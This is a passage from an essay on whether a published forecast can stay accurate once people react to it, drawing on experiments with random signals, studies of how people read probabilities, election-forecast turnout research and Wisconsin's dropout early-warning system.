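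Some groups never finished this reasoning because stopping early cost them little. With the closely matched signals, a subject whose partner followed his signal could expect to earn 1.81 euros by following her own and 1.83 by playing the best reply. With the loosely matched signals, she could expect 1.25 and 1.53. People may go on heeding a random signal for a long time if it costs them only two cents a round.

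In another version, each subject saw both a public signal and a private one. Some groups followed the public signal, some settled between it and 50, and others never agreed. The average distance from 50 was 31.6, compared with 46.7 over the whole game when subjects saw only the public signal. So a random public forecast influences people less when they also receive private messages, as most drivers with a phone do.

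### Forecasts from a die

In *Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Siebert and Yang (2020) used a signal that was itself a forecast of what people would do. Their 87 participants played a game called a stag hunt in fixed groups of three for 40 rounds. A participant who chose B always earned 7 euros. One who chose A earned 12 euros if the other two also chose A, and nothing otherwise.

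Some groups received no forecast. Before each round, the others read either "the majority will choose strategy A" or "the majority will choose strategy B". The experimenter chose between the two by rolling a die. Participants watched the roll on video, and the instructions told them which numbers produced which forecast. The two forecasts were equally likely in one version, while in the other the probability of forecast B was five in six.

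In the first round, 76 per cent of participants without a forecast chose A. All the others happened to receive a forecast of B, and only 37 per cent of them chose A in the version with equal odds and 53 per cent in the version that favoured B. The payoffs explain why a roll of a die could have such an effect. If each of the other two participants chooses A independently with probability p, A earns 12p² on average, which exceeds the 7 from B only if p is above about 76 per cent. Participants without a forecast chose A at almost exactly that rate, so a slight suspicion that somebody might follow the forecast was enough to make B the better choice.

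| | No forecast | A and B equally likely | B five times in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Ended by always choosing A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ended by always choosing B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ended by following the forecast | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Never settled | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The result is weaker in the later rounds. Four of the 22 groups ended up following the die, and every forecast in their last ten rounds came true. Most of the others learned to ignore it. Groups with a forecast earned less on average than those without, but over the whole game the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Siebert and Yang also ran a session in which the forecast was A on five rolls out of six. They saw no effect and left that session out of their analysis. The experiment shows that a random forecast can unsettle people at the start, but with so few groups it is less clear how often the effect lasts.

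Siebert and Yang built on a 2012 experiment by Julie Beugnot and co-authors, in which participants had even less reason to follow the random announcement. Eighty-four students in Barcelona and Copenhagen played in groups of three as workers who chose between working and striking. If all three worked, each earned 40 points, twice as much as a successful striker. Working was also safer, since a lone worker still earned 10 points and a lone striker earned nothing. In rounds without an announcement, the students chose to work 98.6 per cent of the time.

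In the other rounds, one of the students rolled a die in front of everyone, and the experimenter called out "work" if it showed 1 and "strike" otherwise. The students' answers to a questionnaire confirmed that they understood the announcement was random. In sessions that began with these rounds, they still worked only 77 per cent of the time after "strike", compared with 98 per cent after "work". No group settled on striking together, so students who followed a "strike" announcement mostly lost money, and they were slow to learn to ignore it. Students who had first played 20 rounds without announcements were much less affected.

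People may therefore react to a random announcement for a while even when they have no good reason to. If a traffic service started drawing its reports at random, drivers might react much as before for the first few weeks, particularly those new to the bridge. But the service could not count on these reactions continuing for the years over which it wanted its totals to agree.

### Games in which people want to differ

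In all of these coordination games, people earned more by doing the same as others, whereas drivers want to do something different from others. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will give way. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) used a version in which a player who presses on while the other gives way earns $9, and the one who gives way earns $3. If both give way, each earns $7, and if both press on, neither earns anything.

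In Chicken, people who want to differ can also gain from a random draw, provided it gives them different roles. If the players choose independently, the most they can both expect in equilibrium is $5.40 each. If they agree to let a fair coin decide who presses on, each expects $6, and neither wants to break the agreement after seeing the result. The player who is supposed to give way earns $3 by doing so, but nothing by pressing on if the other player also presses on, as agreed.

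The traffic service could use this idea by tossing a coin on the radio to decide whether cars with odd or even number plates should cross tonight. If the coin chose odd plates, an even-plate driver who expected those cars to fill the bridge would have a reason to stay away. A draw between "jam" and "clear" cannot work this way, because it gives every driver the same message. This qualifies the earlier conclusion about avoiders, since a public draw can influence which of them cross the bridge, although it has no comparable power over how many do.

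Duffy and Feltovich tested private recommendations instead of a public coin. Their 192 subjects each played 40 rounds against changing partners, with recommendations in half of the rounds. The instructions gave the probabilities with which the computer would draw each pair of recommendations, and told subjects that they were free to disregard them. A subject saw her partner's recommendation only after both had chosen. Four groups of 48 faced different probabilities:

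| How the computer drew the recommendations | Average payoff if both players obey | How often subjects followed them | How often they would have by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One presses on and the other gives way | $6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| As above two thirds of the time; otherwise both give way | $6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| One presses on and the other gives way 80% of the time; otherwise both press on | $4.80 | 54% | 48% |
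| One presses on and the other gives way 20% of the time; otherwise both give way | $6.80 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often players who ignored the recommendations would have matched them if they played the equilibrium of the game without recommendations.

The recommendations contained information about what the other player was likely to do, though none about the payoffs, so the no-information argument does not apply. In the second scheme, a player who receives "give way" knows that her partner is equally likely to have received either recommendation. If he obeys his, she can expect 5 dollars from giving way and 4.50 from pressing on. If she receives "press on", she knows that he has received "give way", and if he obeys, she earns 9 dollars by pressing on and 7 by giving way.

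The fourth scheme comes closest to the bridge. It usually advises both players to give way, and if both follow its advice they earn more than under any other scheme. But a player who expects her partner to obey earns more by pressing on, an average of 8 dollars instead of 6.56, so the advice would defeat itself if everyone believed it. Subjects ignored the random message. When told to give way, they did so 61 per cent of the time, about the same as the 60 per cent expected by chance, and only 54 per cent of the time in the last five rounds.

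This is only indirect evidence about public forecasts. The experiments gave private advice to two players, whereas a public forecast gives a prediction to thousands of people. Fehr and colleagues note in their 2012 version that advice suggests to people that following it is in their interest, whereas a plain random signal does not. Duffy and Feltovich acknowledge that the word "recommendations" may itself have swayed some of their subjects. A direct test for the traffic service would give people who want to avoid a crowd a random public forecast of that crowd, and none of these experiments did so.

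An earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma, *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, helps explain why people disobey even useful recommendations. Subjects played another version of Chicken, in which following the recommendations would have given the two players a higher average payoff than any equilibrium without them. They obeyed about 80 per cent of the time. They obeyed more often when playing against robots that always followed recommendations, even if another person received the robot's earnings. The remaining disobedience therefore seems to have come from doubt that the other player would obey, not from a wish to be fair or unfair to that player, and a driver can have the same doubt about thousands of others.

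### Reading the future from a burnt bone

People may follow a random draw more faithfully if they do not think it is random. The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested in *Divination – A New Perspective* (1957) that some forms of fortune-telling work for this reason. His main example was the Naskapi, caribou hunters of Labrador, who sometimes decided where to hunt by holding a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals and reading the cracks and burnt spots as a map. Hunters who always returned to the places where they had last succeeded would follow a pattern, and the animals might learn to avoid those places. Moore argued that if the cracks formed at random, hunters who followed them would break this pattern.

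This explanation requires the hunters to believe in the bone. A hunter who believed the cracks showed him where the caribou were would go wherever they pointed, but one who thought them meaningless would overrule them whenever he had a hunch, and his hunches would bring the pattern back.

Moore's claim remains contested. It holds only if the cracks are largely independent of what the hunters already thought, but preparing the bone, heating it and interpreting the marks all leave room for judgement. It also depends on caribou changing their movements in response to past hunts. Moore did not compare the success of hunts with and without divination.

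Even if Moore was right, the bone would help the hunters only because the caribou, whose reactions could spoil the hunt, know nothing about the draw until the hunters arrive. The hunters see the draw and trust it. At the bridge, the drivers who would have to trust the announcement are also the people whose reactions make it false. If they believed the radio as firmly as Moore's hunters believed the bone, about 85 per cent of its announcements would still be wrong.

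## How people read and act on a published probability

The self-consistent figure of 53 per cent at the bridge depends on drivers reacting slightly more strongly to 54 per cent than to 53. This assumption could fail if drivers don't read the number as a probability, or if they understand it but change their plans abruptly when it passes some cutoff.

### Taking a probability for a definite statement

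When a forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain, many people think that it will rain over 30 per cent of the region or for 30 per cent of the day. In a 2020 survey by Fleischhut and colleagues, most German respondents chose one of these two readings. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this a "deterministic construal error", in which people mistake the probability of something for a definite statement about how much of it there will be.

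The researchers first noticed the error in their own experiments with temperature forecasts. Participants saw a single best forecast for either the daytime high or the night-time low, with a bracket showing the range that had an 80 per cent chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36 per cent of participants mistook the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low.

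The researchers tried drawing the bracket with broken lines, blurring its ends and moving the key inside the forecast, but people made the error about as often as before. Some made it even when the forecast was a single temperature followed by a plus-or-minus figure, although they then had to do arithmetic to reach the wrong answer. When the researchers gave the same information in words and numbers without the picture, 94 per cent identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

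Experts make similar mistakes. In another study that Joslyn and Savelli describe, professional weather forecasters looked at a map on which stronger colours meant a higher chance of rain, and a third of them thought the colours meant heavier rain. Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people slip into the definite reading without noticing, because one outcome is easier to think about than several and most decisions are between acting and not acting.

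A traffic service that reads its number out on the radio avoids the problems of pictures, though the rain survey shows that people can misread a plain percentage too. But not every misreading would spoil the forecast. A driver who thinks "a 53 per cent chance of a jam" means a queue over 53 per cent of the bridge is mistaken, but she would still worry more at 60 per cent than at 50. A self-consistent figure requires the chance of a jam to change gradually with the published number, whatever drivers think the number means. That condition fails only if drivers convert the number into a plain "jam" or "clear".

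Experiments also provide good evidence that people can use probabilities. In a 2001 experiment by Patt, farmers in Zimbabwe with little formal schooling chose crops and then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or a dry year. Their choices improved as they went on. Joslyn and her colleagues have repeatedly found that people make better decisions with a numerical probability than with a single definite forecast, and trust the forecast more. This held for people with no more than a high school education as well as for graduates.

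### If every driver rounds the number

Suppose that all the drivers at the bridge read any figure above 50 per cent as "jam" and any other figure as "clear". The chance of a jam is then 20 per cent after a figure above 50 and 90 per cent after any other figure. Only 20 or 90 per cent could therefore be self-consistent, but announcing either one makes the other the true chance. Drivers respond to every published probability as if it were one of two definite reports, and every figure the service announces is wrong by at least 30 points.

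Drivers who each switch abruptly, but at different figures, still react gradually as a group. For the 2,500 drivers who cross after "clear" but not after "jam", and with the bridge's variable capacity as before, the chance of a jam is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.7G(p)

where G(p) is the share of these drivers whose cutoff is below p. The result depends on how far apart the cutoffs are.

| Cutoffs of the 2,500 drivers | Self-consistent figure | Error if the service announces one point too much |
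|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | None | At least 30 points for any figure |
| Spread evenly from 45% to 55% | 50.6% | 8 points |
| Spread evenly from 30% to 70% | 51.8% | 2.8 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 52.9% | 1.7 points |

Even a narrow spread is enough for a self-consistent figure to exist, but the service then has to hit it very precisely.

Some real drivers would probably round at one half, while others would have cutoffs all across the scale. If the others' cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a self-consistent figure exists as long as fewer than one in seven of the 2,500 drivers round. If a third of the drivers round, announcing 50 per cent produces a 67 per cent chance of a jam, announcing 51 per cent produces a 43 per cent chance, and no announcement produces a chance between those two. The service would then have to choose at random between nearby figures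 or accept the error.

The limit of one in seven is so low because the drivers who round do so at 50 per cent, very close to the figure the service needs to announce. If they treated only figures above 70 per cent as "jam", half of all drivers could round and the service could still announce 67 per cent and be right.

### How much cutoffs differ

People differ in the probabilities they attach to words such as "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews finding that each person uses such words fairly consistently, but that one may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 per cent and another at least 75 per cent. Other studies suggest that people are less consistent than this, because the same person may read a word differently in a different context.

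People can read very different probabilities into the same word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, users of Scottish avalanche forecasts gave "likely" values from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters in the study put "likely" at 50 per cent or less, and one thought that "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

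These studies measured what people take a word to mean, whereas a driver who hears "53 per cent" has to act on a number. If drivers act when they consider a jam "likely", the wide disagreement about what that word means suggests that their cutoffs also vary widely. But that is a guess about how drivers think, and their cutoffs may cluster more than the meanings do, at a round number such as 50 per cent.

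Two studies of tornado warnings come closer to measuring action. Both compared maps showing the chance of a tornado with the conventional warning, which only outlines an area at risk. In one, people who saw the probabilities were more ready to protect themselves than those who saw the conventional warning where the chance was above 60 per cent, but about equally ready where it was 40 per cent or lower. In the other, the difference appeared above 50 per cent. This pattern could mean that most people start to act at a probability near the middle of the scale. It could also mean that readiness rises gradually with the probability and passes the level produced by the conventional warning. The service therefore cannot tell from this pattern whether its drivers' response will change abruptly at some probability.

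### The chance of winning an election

Election forecasters now publish both a candidate's expected share of the vote and her chance of winning, and the two numbers can look very different. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). If polls put a candidate at 52 per cent with a standard error of two percentage points, older reports would have called the race a dead heat, but her chance of winning is 84 per cent.

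In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people read projected vote shares and chances of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race, giving the vote share of the candidate closer to the participant's views, her chance of winning, or both. The strongest projection was a vote share of 55 per cent, which corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning.

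| What participants saw | Average vote share they expected | Average chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| An 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, while people who saw the vote share thought the race was nearly even. Some confused the two quantities, and 8.6 per cent of the participants who saw only a chance of winning gave a vote share within one point of that number. Hardly anyone made the opposite mistake, so people seem to think in vote shares unless prompted otherwise. Showing both numbers reduced the confusion to 2.1 per cent.

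*High Chances and Close Margins*, by Urminsky and colleagues, also found in five studies that a forecast sounds more decisive when given as a chance than as the equivalent margin. Participants bet more money when they saw forecasts as chances, even if they knew basketball well. In one example from Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, a forecast gave a basketball team either an 84 per cent chance of winning or an expected lead of 10 points.

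A self-consistent forecast is still possible. In the table above, participants who saw 87 per cent reported a chance of about 70, roughly halfway back towards 50. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes a similar "compressed" pattern in experiments on gambles and on learning from data. If drivers at the original bridge moved every published figure towards 50 in the same proportion, the self-consistent figure would rise only from 52.9 to 53.6 per cent. The service doesn't need to correct the misreading if it allows for it when choosing the figure to publish.

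### Whether published chances keep voters at home

Westwood and colleagues then tested whether the numbers change what people do. In an online game, 1,171 participants started with $15 and played five rounds as members of one of two teams. Before each round, they saw their team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers had drawn both numbers at random. Participants could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost.

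A vote could improve a player's result by at most $4, so it was worth its $1 cost only if it had more than a 25 per cent chance of deciding the round. Players trying to earn as much as possible should therefore have voted only when the odds were very close to even, and turnout should have dropped abruptly outside that range. Instead, it fell gradually as the chance moved away from 50 per cent. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower at a 70 per cent chance than at even odds, and 6.9 points lower at 90 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2).

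This is the most direct evidence here that a group reacts gradually to a published probability. However, the two estimates come from a fitted straight line, which would not show a small jump. The researchers also detected no effect from changes in the projected vote share, but those shares ranged only from 40 to 60 per cent, which left little variation for estimating an effect.

Misunderstanding does not explain the decline. After each round, participants reported the numbers they had seen, and leaving out those who got the probability wrong hardly changed the result. The decline was also no different among people who did well on a test of reasoning about probabilities.

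Critics doubted that much could be learned about real elections from the game. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the first experiment were underconfident, since they reported a lower chance than the one they had seen. Gelman could not find the basis for this claim, but the drop from 87 to 70 per cent supports it. To reconcile the two sides, the political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that people may mentally lower the chance but still picture an easy victory, and that this picture could be what keeps them from voting.

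Urminsky pointed out that neither his experiments nor the first one by Westwood and colleagues had found a significant effect on whether people said they would vote. His combined test had 854 participants and gave a p-value of 0.13. One of the researchers behind the game replied that 93 per cent of their survey respondents had said they would vote, which left little room for an effect, and that saying so takes no effort. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether published chances could swing an election.

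Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive at best. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, but an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast. They also describe how, on the night of the 2018 American elections, the website FiveThirtyEight briefly and wrongly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' price on a betting market rose above 50 per cent, and government bond yields briefly jumped. Traders may have been reacting to the website, or to the same early vote counts that had caused its error.

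If the effect in the game carried over to an election, publishing a forecast could greatly change a candidate's chance of winning. Gelman's candidate has an expected 52 per cent of the vote and an 84 per cent chance of winning. Suppose that 60 per cent of each side's supporters would vote if nobody published a forecast, and that only her supporters react to one, as strongly as the players did. Publishing 84 per cent would then reduce her expected share to about 49.5 per cent and her chance of winning to about 40 per cent. The self-consistent forecast, which would still be correct after her supporters reacted to it, is 66 per cent.

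If both sides lost the same proportion of their voters, her share would not change, and 84 per cent would still be right after publication. The forecaster therefore needs to know how differently the two sides react, which is harder to measure than the overall effect on turnout. Westwood and colleagues argue that the leader's side reacted more in 2016, because Hillary Clinton was ahead and the websites with probabilistic forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences.

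An error in a published probability would also be hard to detect. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper in which Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to evaluate such forecasts against results. An election forecaster gets one presidential result every four years, while a traffic service can check its figures against hundreds of evenings a year.

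### Schools that act on a cutoff

Institutions often turn a probability into a category before anyone acts on it, so everyone who uses the category has the same cutoff. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used machine learning to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list that labelled each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

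Farina and Perdomo use this system as their example of an abrupt response. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, they write that pupils' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff, and they give a formula in which pupils above the cutoff are much less likely to graduate than pupils below it. In their paper on minimal deployments, they call the assumption of a weak and gradual influence "patently false in practice", citing the same evidence and other studies.

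The original study is much more cautious. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) explain that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy", because it should lead the school to help the pupil graduate. To see whether it did, they compared pupils just above and below the cutoff. The system added a margin of about 3 points to each pupil's score and gave a red (high-risk) label if the result was below 78.5 per cent. A pupil with a score of 75 per cent would therefore get a red label and one with 76 per cent a yellow label, even though they were otherwise very similar.

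| Change of label at the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 | 1,888 |

The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or even slight harm, and Perdomo and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the labels had no effect. Farina and Perdomo's formula also cannot hold for all pupils on either side of the cutoff, since nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group did. It makes sense only for pupils right at the cutoff, where the study does not establish a jump. Farina and Perdomo's theorems do not depend on this example.

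A weak effect would not be surprising. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it, and about a third of districts did not use the system regularly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the department neither prescribed what schools should do about the scores nor systematically recorded what they did. Everyone saw the same cutoff, but each school decided whether to respond to a red label with tutoring, counselling or nothing. Perdomo and colleagues summarise a randomized trial of early-warning systems in 73 other schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes measured.

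Suppose, though, that the estimate of 4.8 points is exactly right, and that a pupil has a 73 per cent chance of graduating if he is labelled moderate-risk. A score of 73 per cent, which is below the cutoff of 75.5, would put him in the high-risk group and raise his chance to 77.8 per cent. A score of 77.8 would take him out of that group and return his chance to 73 per cent. No score can exactly match the chance that results from it, but a score close to the cutoff would be off by at most about two and a half points.

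The system's actual errors were many times larger. In groups of pupils where 80 per cent went on to graduate, the scores were around 35 per cent for White pupils and 60 per cent for the others. A forecast that prompts schools to help would be expected to give scores that turn out too low, but an effect of 5 points cannot explain a gap of 20 to 45. In Wisconsin, ordinary miscalibration was a far bigger problem for the published probabilities than any reaction to them.
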